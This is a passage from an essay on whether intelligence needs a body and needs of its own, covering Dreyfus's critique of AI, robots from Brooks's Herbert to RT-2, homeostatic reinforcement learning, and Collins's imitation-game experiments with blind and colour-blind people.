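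Jaeger and colleagues could accept much of this. They disagree with Maturana's view that every organism is a cognitive agent. They exclude machines because they think no algorithm can have its own goals or fully solve the relevance problem. Their case depends on those two claims, and the appeal to continuity adds little to it.

### How much does a need contribute?

Having needs is not enough for general intelligence. A bacterium has needs in the fullest sense, but it isn't very intelligent. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say it is too simple to have a mistaken model of the world. It can fail to find food at the top of a gradient, but it can't revise its expectations as a result, because on their account its predictive models change only through natural selection.

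Barandiaran and Moreno, two philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, say metabolism may explain how purposes and norms originate in living things. But they think a nervous system is necessary for behaviour to grow more complex without a fixed limit. If so, metabolic need is at most one ingredient of general intelligence, and it remains an open question how much the other ingredients depend on it.

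Macrine goes further and says that intelligence and the ability to generate goals vary independently. The nematode worm *C. elegans* generates its own goals but has minimal intelligence, while large language models have high intelligence but generate no goals. If both examples are right, having needs of one's own is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. But Macrine states this in passing, in a paper about how people perceive chatbots, and a defender of the 1988 claim would deny that language models are really intelligent.

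In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Jaeger told Sheffield that the intelligence of even a simple living being differs fundamentally from present machine intelligence, because the living being first has to work out what is important to it. This is hard to believe of a bacterium, which barely has a relevance problem by Dreyfus's standards, since it responds to certain chemicals in much the same way whatever else is going on. If following a chemical gradient counts as finding what is relevant, a simple circuit with a chemical sensor and a motor could do something very similar.

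Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the circuit only imitates the bacterium, because nothing is at stake for the circuit. Roli and colleagues add that even bacteria must have some ability to exploit new opportunities, since more complex behaviour had to evolve from something. But bacteria seem to do this mostly over many generations, not within the life of a single cell. Their more impressive examples of improvisation are crows and chimpanzees, which have needs but also have large brains and learn a great deal during their lives.

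It may still be true that things matter only to systems with needs, whatever needs do for intelligence. In that case, would the system have to be alive? Yin and Wu's answer is more practical than Jaeger's. They distinguish a reward, as in reinforcement learning, from a concern, which reflects some way in which the system itself is vulnerable. They warn that labelling a variable "energy" or "pain" doesn't turn it into a concern. For that, it would have to meet four conditions:

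- It helps to maintain the organisation that lets the system operate.
- It constrains what the system does in several areas, not just in one task.
- The system becomes vulnerable if something disturbs it.
- The system's own history can change it.

A score in a video game fails the first condition, since the program that plays the game runs just as well after losing. A robot's battery level might meet it if the robot must find its own electricity or break down permanently. Yin and Wu add that meeting all four conditions would show only that the variable functions as a concern, not that the system feels anything. The conditions are stated without reference to cells or metabolism, so engineers can try to build a machine that meets them.

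## What happened when these ideas were built into machines?

Engineers gave machines bodies before they tried giving them needs. In the early 1980s, a typical mobile robot built a model of its surroundings, planned a route through the model, and then moved. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the robot had to work out which of its stored facts were now wrong. AI researchers call this the frame problem, which Hubert Dreyfus treated as one version of the relevance problem.

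Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, avoided the problem of keeping an internal model of the world up to date by building robots that checked their sensors instead. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) quotes Brooks's slogan that "the best model of the world is the world itself". The slogan resembles Heidegger's ideas, though Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him.

Each robot ran several layers of simple behaviour at once. The lowest steered it away from anything close, another made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still dodged people while it crossed the room. One of these robots, Herbert, roamed the lab collecting empty drink cans without a map of the building.

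Dreyfus called this an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants. They responded to a few fixed features that their sensors could pick up, and Brooks had put off the question of learning. Herbert treated every drink can the same way, whereas a person might see one as rubbish, an ashtray or evidence of who was in the room last night. Dreyfus concluded that Brooks had avoided the relevance problem by building robots for which the same features are always relevant.

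Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, also thought the approach had a limit. He agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. On that view, Herbert was held back by a lack of concepts rather than a lack of needs.

In the 1990s, Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett moved on to Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, handle objects and protect itself. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that there had been progress on all of them, only slower than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that the students wouldn't have left if there had been progress, which is a weak argument. He made a better one by repeating his brother's old joke that one might as well say the first monkey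 to climb a tree was making progress towards flying to the moon. But we can't tell from Cog's failure which ingredient was missing. Brooks himself wondered whether living systems have some necessary feature that "at this point we simply do not get".

### A penguin that makes no plans

In 1986, graduate students invited Dreyfus to MIT to explain why AI researchers should read *Being and Time*. The discussion helped inspire Pengi, a program that Agre and Chapman (1987) presented as a theory of everyday activity. Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin and hostile bees kick blocks of ice at each other.

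A conventional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34. Pengi instead keeps track of "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which may be one bee now and a different one a moment later. Agre and Chapman (1988) explain in *What are plans for?* that this kind of label defines a thing by its relation to the player and to what the player is doing. The approach is an attempt to program Heidegger's idea that people first encounter things as something to use or deal with.

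Suppose no block is in line with a bee, but one block, if kicked to the right, would stop against another and then be in line. A planning program would list four steps: go to the block, kick it right, go round to the top, and kick it at the bee. It would then have to keep checking that nothing had spoiled the plan. Pengi detects an arrangement in which the first kick looks promising, and makes that kick. Once the block has stopped, it detects a block in line with a bee, and kicks again. Because Pengi has no list of steps, it has no plan to repair if the bee moves away halfway through.

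Pengi played "a pretty decent game" and sometimes combined its routines in useful ways that its makers hadn't foreseen. It also did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it for.

Dreyfus thought Agre had understood readiness-to-hand better than he himself had at the time, because in Pengi a block is purely something to kick, not an object with "kickable" added to its description. But a rule still fixed the response to each arrangement. Pengi didn't learn, and its makers had decided in advance everything that could matter in its world. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, had already conceded most of this. He said the best criticisms of Pengi were that it works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice, and can't recognize some kinds of new situation. He thought an ability to learn skills might fix all three.

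Chapman's article also describes a smaller program, Blockhead, that shows what this approach does well. Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks, such as one that spells "fruitcake". With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and a program that tries to describe the whole scene soon has too many possibilities to handle. Blockhead moves a handful of markers around the image and ignores everything they don't touch, and its central part is a circuit of only 152 logic gates. If the block it needs is under a pile of others, it moves those to the table one by one without recording which they are.

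So a machine can ignore irrelevant facts without first examining them, which Dreyfus's regress might have led one to doubt. Blockhead has no needs, either. But Chapman had decided what was worth marking, and he had only one task to decide it for. (There is also a dispute about whether such programs are as new as they seem. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, contested the claim that rapid interaction with a changing world is beyond the reach of symbolic theories.)

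### The rabbit and the rover

Dreyfus had more hope for the work of Walter Freeman, a Berkeley neuroscientist who spent decades recording from rabbits' brains. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. It then learns by strengthening the connections between neurons that were active together. The better the food satisfies the rabbit's need, the more those connections strengthen.

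When the rabbit is next hungry and meets a similar smell, its whole olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive smells, bursts into disordered activity. The activity then settles into a pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. The rabbit has a separate pattern for each kind of smell it has learned. Freeman reported that the pattern depends more on what the smell means to the rabbit than on the stimulus itself, and that learning one new smell shifts the patterns for all the others.

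If this is right, the rabbit's brain goes straight into a state of readiness to eat, without first identifying the carrot and looking up what carrots are for. Dreyfus thought a brain could produce Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc this way, with past experience changing how things look. He also accepted Freeman's point that the brain jumps between distinct patterns, so a digital computer can model it. The 2007 essay does not use his 1972 objection to the definite states of digital machines.

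Dreyfus added that, with Freeman's help, even the horse-racing case no longer seemed a mystery. Freeman's model explains how a familiar smell becomes significant to a rabbit, whose brain has changed because it has eaten carrots before. But it's much less clear how the model would handle a fact that has never mattered before. A gambler may never have bet on a bereaved jockey, yet still sees what the obituary means for the race.

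Freeman and several engineers put a version of the model into a robot. In *Intentional Control for Planetary Rover SRR2K*, Kozma, Huntsberger and colleagues describe 32 experiments with a 7-kilogram rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The rover had to cross an indoor patch of sand and rocks, about five metres square, to reach a given spot. It could turn 45 degrees left or right or drive forward 25 centimetres, and each step took 30 to 40 seconds.

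At first, the rover couldn't tell from its camera that a rock was an obstacle. It drove into the rock, shook, backed up half a metre and turned away. The shaking also triggered learning that linked the jolt to what the camera had just shown, so the rover could later turn before it hit anything. In the paper's test run, it brushed some small rocks, steered well for about twenty steps, ran one wheel into a large rock, and reached the goal. Kozma and colleagues called its performance "not yet flawless" and said they had had little time for tuning.

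The paper holds that real intentionality has to come from within an agent, yet the trainer chose the rover's goals. The full model has a unit for internal states such as hunger, fear and frustration, but the team replaced it with a plain reinforcement signal for simplicity. The battery lasted about six hours, far longer than any run, so the rover was never at risk of running out of power. The experiment therefore did not test whether needs help a machine learn what matters.

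### A body very much like ours

Even a perfect version of Freeman's model wouldn't have satisfied Dreyfus. The things a rabbit finds significant depend on its being a rabbit. He argued that for a machine to find the same things significant as people do, its program would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He saw no chance of anyone building that.

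Dreyfus repeats the 1988 claim here but explains more clearly where the difficulty lies. He now says that a computer would need a vast amount of detail about us, instead of saying that it is the wrong kind of thing to have intelligence. Because his reason concerns acting intelligently "in our world", it leaves open whether a machine with another sort of body could be intelligent in its own way.

Dreyfus's 2007 essay reviewed a book by Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at Stirling who thought that robotics was already becoming Heideggerian. Wheeler accepted some internal representations in robots, provided that they were tied to a particular action, such as a signal that stands for "obstacle on my left" and nothing more. Dreyfus objected that the robot would then have to work out which of its representations was relevant, so the original problem would return.

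Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, replied by dividing the problem in two. One part is how to act sensibly within a given context, and he thought special-purpose mechanisms could deal with that. One example is a robot cricket that the biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb built in the 1990s. Female crickets find a mate by following the male's song. The robot turned towards whichever of its two ears responded first, and the circuit that made it turn worked properly only for a song of roughly the right pitch and rhythm. Other sounds had little effect on the robot, so it didn't have to pick the song out from a list of sounds.

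The other part is how to move between contexts when there is no fixed list of them. Wheeler appealed to what he called continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system continuously influence one another, so that each part's job can change as the whole system changes. Freeman's rabbit brain seems to work this way, so Wheeler and Dreyfus disagree less than it first appears. Both think that flexible switching comes from this sort of interaction, and they argue mostly about whether representations play any role in it.

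Wheeler's answer works for the cricket, but the cricket's problem is easy because the same song always matters to it. For changing contexts, he identifies a kind of mechanism that might work, but that is not yet a robot that notices the obituary. Neither of his mechanisms requires hunger or a human body, so if he is right, relevance doesn't depend on needs in the way Dreyfus thought.

### Giving a machine something like hunger

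In a footnote, Dreyfus said that Freeman's model needed to be combined with reinforcement learning. Smelling a carrot may prepare the rabbit to eat, but the rabbit also has to learn how to get to the carrot, which requires its brain to predict rewards. In most reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns a reward. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, which derives the reward from the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process that keeps things like body temperature and blood sugar within safe limits.

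The theory gives each internal quantity a set point, which is its ideal level. In the simplest case, with only one quantity:

- drive = the distance between the current level and the set point
- reward = the drive before an action minus the drive after it

Suppose the set point for food is 10. An animal at level 4 has a drive of 6. If it eats three units, it moves to level 7, where its drive is 3, so the meal is worth 6 − 3 = +3. An animal at level 9 has a drive of 1. The same three units take it to level 12, which is past the set point, so its drive rises to 2. For this animal, the meal is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

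When an animal has several needs, its drive is its combined distance from meeting them all. Suppose it is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Using straight-line distance, its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking 4 units leaves only the food shortage, a drive of 3, so the drink is worth +2. Eating 3 units instead leaves a drive of 4, so the meal is worth only +1. The animal should therefore drink first, even though no rule ranks water above food.

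This partly answers Dreyfus, who complained that a machine's objectives are a fixed list that it checks now and then. Here, the value of everything the machine encounters changes with its condition. The machine also doesn't require built-in knowledge of what it needs. It could start with a drive of 6 and no information about food, try things at random, and discover that eating helps, much like the restless baby who doesn't yet know about milk.

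But the machine learns only how to satisfy a need that somebody has already specified. The designer chose food and water as the quantities to track and 10 as the set point, and nothing in the equations adds a new quantity or changes what counts as satisfaction. Dreyfus's indeterminate needs include ones that nobody specified in advance, such as what a man comes to need when he falls in love. One could write a program that invents new quantities, but it would need a way to tell good ones from pointless ones, and homeostatic reinforcement learning doesn't provide that.

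Yin and Wu's warning also applies here, because calling a variable "food" doesn't make it matter to the machine. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, give the example of a phone programmed to signal for its charger more and more urgently as the battery runs down. If nobody plugs it in, the phone loses nothing, because it will work just as well once someone charges it.

### Machines that can be damaged

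In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors that could detect strain or a tear anywhere in the body. Most engineers try to make robots tough, but Man and Damasio wanted theirs to be vulnerable, so that a robot would have a condition of its own to look after and could judge events by whether they threatened it. They hoped this would lead to something like feelings and more flexible behaviour. The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* similarly suggests that sensors for pain and pleasure could be the basis for artificial emotions that guide a machine's thinking.

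In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. What a network classified could speed up or slow down its own learning, so mistakes could damage its ability to learn. They then kept changing which labels went with which pictures. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

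This is some of the most direct evidence that having something at stake can help a machine learn, but it's quite limited. The benefit came from a link between success and learning speed, and an engineer might get the same result from an ordinary rule for adjusting the learning speed. Also, a network that copes with shuffled labels is still doing a task somebody else chose.

Progress with physical bodies has been slower. Beaulieu and Kriegman list robots that change shape to recover from an injury, robots that stick themselves back together, and small "biobots" made entirely of living tissue. They think most such machines only withstand damage, whereas an organism works to prevent it and grows new parts to suit its circumstances. In 2025, engineers at Columbia University came closer to this with robots made of magnetic bars that can join together and absorb spare bars. One pyramid-shaped robot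 added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The study examined growth and repair but didn't test whether having something to lose makes a robot better at solving problems.

Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that if embodiment means taking part in making and maintaining oneself, a program that never moves could in principle be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

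### Robots that read first

The most capable general-purpose robots of the past few years were built using nearly the opposite approach. Their developers start with a model trained on text and images from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work so that it can produce movements as well as words. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) was an early controlled test of whether learning from the web first helps a robot. The researchers trained versions of the same 5-billion-connection network on the same robot data. A version that started from scratch succeeded on 9% of tasks involving unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, while one that had first learned from the web succeeded on 42%. Larger versions did better still.

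The robot also learned something from the web data about what objects are good for. When researchers asked for an object that could serve as an improvised hammer, a version of RT-2 that wrote a short plan before moving chose a rock. RT-2 also chose an energy drink for someone who was tired, without ever having been tired itself. Roli and colleagues had imagined a robot that could find a new use for an engine block only by bumping into it. RT-2 seems to have learned about using rocks as hammers from people, who already used them that way. But it learned no new movements from the web and could only apply familiar ones to new objects.

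In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes it hadn't seen in training, where it put away dishes and tidied bedrooms. A version trained without web data was clearly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, while removing data from other robots hurt performance more generally. Language and pictures from the web therefore seem to help the robot work out which object a person means, and data from other robots seems to help it handle that object.

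A successor the company released later that year also learned from its own attempts at jobs such as making espresso and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest jobs, this more than doubled the amount of work it finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures. Its reward depended on whether it completed the job and how quickly. This is an objective only in the plainest sense, because the robot is no worse off when it fails.

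*VLM4VLA* (2026) compared many pretrained models as starting points for robot control. Pretrained models consistently did better than models trained from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it would control a robot. Extra training on questions about physical tasks didn't reliably help either. Being able to talk sensibly about physical objects apparently does little to prepare a model to handle them, as Merleau-Ponty would have expected.

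The 1988 claim depends more on whether acting in the world, in turn, makes a system better at thinking in general. *PaLM-E* (2023), a study by Google and the Technical University of Berlin, provides some evidence on this. The researchers trained language models further on a mixture of images, text and robot data, then checked how well they still did on ordinary language tasks. The smallest model lost 87% of its earlier performance at producing language, and the largest, with 562 billion connections, lost about 4%. These results do not suggest that giving a system a body improves its thinking in general.

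This result isn't strong evidence against the claim, however. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the training mixture, so it may have had little to do with the losses, and most of the tasks were not ones that physical experience would be expected to help with. A better test would take two copies of the same model, train one by having it act through a robot for a long time, give the other an equal amount of extra reading, and then compare them on new problems unrelated to robots.

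## How much can be understood without the usual body and senses?

People who lack many of the usual bodily abilities can also help show what a body contributes to thinking. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a sixty-year-old woman with cerebral palsy who was blind from birth. She couldn't use her hands, even to read braille, so other people had read to her all her life. She spoke fluently, and Sacks found her unusually intelligent and well read.

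In the early 1990s, a television series presented Madeleine's case as a challenge to Hubert Dreyfus's claim that an intelligence needs a body. Dreyfus's opponent in the programme was Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who was building Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense facts. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could acquire common sense without the usual body, a computer might too.

### Collins's two theses

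The sociologist Harry Collins took Lenat's side about bodies, although he thought computers couldn't be intelligent because nobody could socialise them. Dreyfus had argued that lions would not share our concept of a chair, because their knees don't bend as ours do. Collins thought Dreyfus was confusing what a community needs with what each of its members needs. Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, separates two claims:

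- **The social embodiment thesis:** the bodies typical of a community shape its language and its way of life. People talk about chairs as they do because most people can sit on one.
- **The minimal embodiment thesis:** an individual can learn that language, and the understanding that comes with it, with only enough of a body to join in the conversation. This might mean a brain, ears and a larynx, or substitutes for them.

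Both sides accepted the social thesis and argued about the minimal one. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it. Collins thought this was because the lion would have lived mostly among other lions. He argued that a cub capable of conversation, if raised among people, would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its legs are different from ours.

In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) uses "interactional expertise" to mean fluency in the talk of a field without the ability to do its work. A tennis coach who never played seriously may have it, and so may the manager of a large scientific project. Collins applied this distinction between talking and doing to colour-blindness and deafness. He later proposed that in a purely verbal test, someone as fluent as possible would be indistinguishable from someone who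 can also do the work.

### Why Madeleine isn't like a computer

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, replied that Madeleine was "certainly not like a computer". She was an expert at dealing with people, and she had physical and emotional feelings. She also had a body, with an inside and an outside, that other people could move around in the world. She could therefore empathise with others and imagine much of what they did. Dreyfus thought she might have learned by imagining many situations rather than by storing facts as Cyc did.

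Dreyfus used one of Lenat's own examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus suggested that people work this out by imagining how they would feel in front of the shop, and how they would get closer to something behind glass. Madeleine may well have done the same. But current language models also get such sentences right, so it seems possible to do this without ever having had a body.

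In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, a four-part exchange, Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) set out how far they agreed. The philosopher Evan Selinger focused on how anyone learns a first language, and challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but added that Selinger's argument requires only a vestigial body. He thought it more useful to find out whether, and how, the ability to become socialised declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus granted that both had a point, but still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

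Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, went further and called his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty". Madeleine's body was unusual, but she had inherited a human brain, which evolved along with hands, upright walking and elaborate speech. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes and never learn to talk, so immersion in conversation isn't enough without the right kind of brain. A computer doesn't start with such a brain, but if engineers managed to give it one, Collins thinks it could learn a human culture from conversation alone, without a body that could take part in the culture's other activities.

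Collins also discusses what he calls the generalised body, which includes a sense of up and down, of front and back, of movement, and of bonding with others. Madeleine had all of these. He accepts that a machine might need them too, but complains that nobody who defends the idea has said how much one could take away before understanding fails.

The argument about brains explains how creatures that can learn a language came to exist, but it doesn't show that only evolution in bodies can produce a system that learns one. Language models became fluent within a few years of Collins's article, so the failure of cats and dogs to learn a language is no longer much evidence about computers. Collins doubts, however, that training on text amounts to socialisation.

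Madeleine's case is weaker evidence than either side claimed. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans admit in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that Sacks's account isn't a reliable source for their purposes, because he was writing mainly about her hands. They therefore turned to experiments.

### Passing as someone else

One experiment adapts Turing's imitation game. A judge who belongs to some group sends typed questions to two hidden people. One also belongs to the group and answers naturally, and the other pretends to belong. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender has apparently learned to talk as the group does.

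*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) tested whether colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision. Colour-blind people spend their lives hearing others talk about colours they can't tell apart, and judges with normal colour vision couldn't distinguish them from other people with normal colour vision. People with normal colour vision did much worse at posing as colour-blind. People without perfect pitch also failed to pass as people who have it, presumably because perfect pitch is rare and most people hear little talk about what it is like. These results fit Collins's view that passing depends on whom one has spent time with.

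Ribeiro and Lima suggested that differences between the judges explain part of the pattern. People with normal vision tend to think that colour-blind drivers read traffic lights by the lamps' position. Colour-blind judges know this is a mistake, so they can use it to catch a pretender with normal vision. Judges with normal vision have less practice at seeing their own habits from outside, and may ask easier questions. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that judges matter, but reply that the colour-blind pretenders still had to come up with plausible answers. They are right, although whether a pretender passes then depends partly on how searching the questions are.

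Collins also took the test himself. He had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, talking physics with them over lunch but never doing a calculation or helping to build anything. A physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

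Collins tried again in 2015, after drifting away from the field. He reports the marks for eight new questions in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). One asked what happens to a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies if its laser is ten times as powerful. The highest possible mark was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists |
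|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The social scientists who did the marking could hardly tell the experts from anyone else, so a test of this kind means little unless the judges know the subject. Collins also found that some of his own knowledge was out of date. He had marked the physicists down on why one might build a detector underground because he thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity as wind moves the air. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground matter more.

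These results are impressive for someone who couldn't do the physics, but the rules helped him. The first test banned mathematical questions, and the organisers removed signs of personal style from the answers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objects that a mathematical problem would have exposed him. Collins and Evans had said many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimenter in the field told the reviewer that it was central to the work.

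The tests also provide little evidence about how much understanding depends on having a body. Collins says he effectively had no body with respect to gravitational-wave physics, because he never practised it. But he had seen mirrors, felt things shake and visited laboratories, and any of this may have helped him follow the conversation. His success counts against Dreyfus's view that one has to practise a skill to understand it, but it doesn't show that someone with only a minimal body could understand physics.

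### Crossing a street

Blindness is a harder test because sight contributes so much to everyday life. When Collins and Evans first ran imitation games with people who had been blind from an early age, they expected to find the limit of what people can understand through talk alone, and were surprised not to. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

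In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison under tighter control. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a street at traffic lights and to say what they would notice and decide. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and one from the age of three. Each person did the task twice, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, when pretending to see, described making eye contact with the driver of a turning car. When answering honestly, the same person described listening to the traffic, feeling for the button and lining up with a guide dog.

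Judges then saw the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Arsal and colleagues measured the judges' performance with *d*′, a statistic that is 0 for pure guessing. The percentages below are the share of answers that a judge with a given *d*′ would get right if they favoured neither answer. Each is the area under the standard normal curve up to half of *d*′.

| Judges | Spotting sighted people who posed as blind | Spotting blind people who posed as sighted |
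|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

The bottom right result went against the prediction. If the blind pretenders had fully mastered sighted people's talk, the sighted judges would have been guessing, but they did better than that. So the strong version of Collins's proposal failed here, though not by much. The blind judges couldn't detect what gave the pretenders away, and their 55% was not reliably better than guessing.

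It is hard to say what the sighted judges picked up on. They may have noticed some detail that only people who see would mention, or some may have recognised people who talked like themselves. The sighted speakers were mostly undergraduates, as were the judges, while the blind speakers were about twenty years older on average. Also, none of the eight blind speakers was completely without sight. Five could see hand movements or had very poor vision, and the other three could perceive some light.

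### What blind people know about colour

A person might pass in conversation just by repeating the right phrases. John Locke thought that people born blind could never really understand colour. Someone who agrees with him can still accept that blind people learn that bananas are yellow, much as one might memorise a foreign country's postcodes.

Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared how 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people understood colour, according to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. They asked what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. Blind people sometimes gave different answers (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022), but the two groups reasoned in much the same way. For example, both thought that two bananas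 would probably match, and gave similar reasons. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, whose colours they could not have learned from other people.

The blind participants were thus weaker on the isolated facts than on the principles. An earlier study by Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), found something similar. Blind and sighted people sorted animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and ordered them by size and height. The two groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour.

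This was unexpected, because sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Instead, they seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A person who knows that bats are flying mammals can work out that they probably have fur and wings, but can't work out in the same way that flamingos are pink.

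So talk can give people enough understanding to work out things that nobody has described to them. The 1988 argument said a machine would lack this ability without our needs and our kind of body. These people had human needs and most of a human body, however, so their cases don't refute that argument.

### What the human cases can't test

Hunger seems to have helped prompt Madeleine to start using her hands. Sacks suggested that her nurses sometimes leave her food slightly out of reach. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out, found a bagel and brought it to her mouth. According to Sacks, this was the first time in sixty years that she had used her hands to do anything. She went on to explore the shapes of things, asked for clay, and became known locally as a sculptor.

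Madeleine's reaching for the bagel is an excellent example of Dreyfus's point that hunger makes one movement, among many, worth repeating. But she had been talking intelligently about the world for decades before she picked it up, which suggests that a person can understand a great deal without using their hands. Her case can't show what she would have understood if she had never been hungry.

She also had a social life. Ribeiro and Lima point out that she was a daughter and a friend, who could ask for food, complain about a bad day and give her opinion on other people's lives. Collins and Evans accept this for the sake of argument, and ask where she learned about those lives if not from conversation. Stressing her social life helps Collins's argument. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment*, Collins (2016) finds the idea of a socialised agent with no body interesting, but calls a human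 being with a body and no socialisation "unimaginable".

The colour-blind participants, the blind participants and Collins all had needs and grew up among other people. Their cases therefore test only the thesis about the body, and only parts of it, since they were all alive and could come to harm. No human case could properly test the thesis about needs, because everyone has needs, such as hunger, from infancy.

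### How do language models compare?

Language models with no senses are trained on far more text than anyone could read to Madeleine. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how well four such models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, capture what about 4,400 words mean to people. The human ratings used for comparison came from two earlier surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500.

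Some of the ratings had little directly to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is or how early in life people learn it. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, touch, smell and other senses, or how much they use the hands, feet or another part of the body in dealing with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the first kind, further away on the senses and furthest away on bodily action. For example, a model might rate the pleasantness of "flower" much as people do, but differ on how much people experience flowers by smelling or picking them.

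The models that had learned from images as well as text came closer to people on dimensions related to vision. They were also newer and differed in other ways, but general improvement wouldn't obviously help most with vision, so the images probably contributed.

One would expect this pattern if some understanding depends on the senses and the body, but it is less clear how much understanding the models lack. The questions are about experience, and a person blind from birth might also give unusual answers about how much people know lightning by sight and how much by sound, while still understanding what lightning is. The results would be more informative if the researchers had also compared the models with blind people.

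Results from other tests are more mixed. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues described pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other stimuli to GPT models in text and asked how similar they were. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six modalities. From the colour judgements, the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel, in which red shades through purple into blue. GPT-4 had also been trained on images, but this didn't improve its judgements about vision in particular, which fits what Studdiford and colleagues found about judging objects.

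These findings are compatible because the tasks are different. Text contains a lot of information about how colours relate to one another, since people write about comparing and mixing them. It may contain less about how much people use their feet when dealing with a ladder, which hardly anyone writes down. If so, the gap that Xu and colleagues found on bodily action comes partly from what people leave out of their writing, and better data, such as videos of people at work, might narrow it without giving the model a body. Seeing pictures doesn't guarantee good perception, though, since current models have trouble comparing the lengths of lines.

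A difference between a language model and people is also hard to trace to one cause. A blind person lacks sight but otherwise has a life similar to a sighted person's. A language model lacks senses, hunger, movement and childhood, and the absence of any of these might explain why it differs from people on the word "bread".

### A thinker that has never sensed anything

A language model at least receives text. In the 2024 paper on sensory grounding, Chalmers considers a more extreme case, a "pure thinker" that can think but has never had any senses. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man whom God creates fully grown and floating in empty space, unable to see and with his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that the man would still know that he exists.

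Chalmers's case rests on thoughts that seem to have no sensory content, such as thoughts about logic and mathematics. Thinking that there is no largest prime number doesn't seem to require any idea of how something looks or feels. If such thoughts don't depend on the senses, a being could have them without ever having sensed anything. A language model's lack of senses then wouldn't by itself show that it can't think. Chalmers doesn't claim this proves that language models do think, since they might lack something else that thinking requires.

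The objection that people get their idea of number from counting fingers and pebbles concerns only how people acquire the idea. A pure thinker would have to get its concepts in some other way. It might come into existence with the right internal organisation, as Avicenna's man does.

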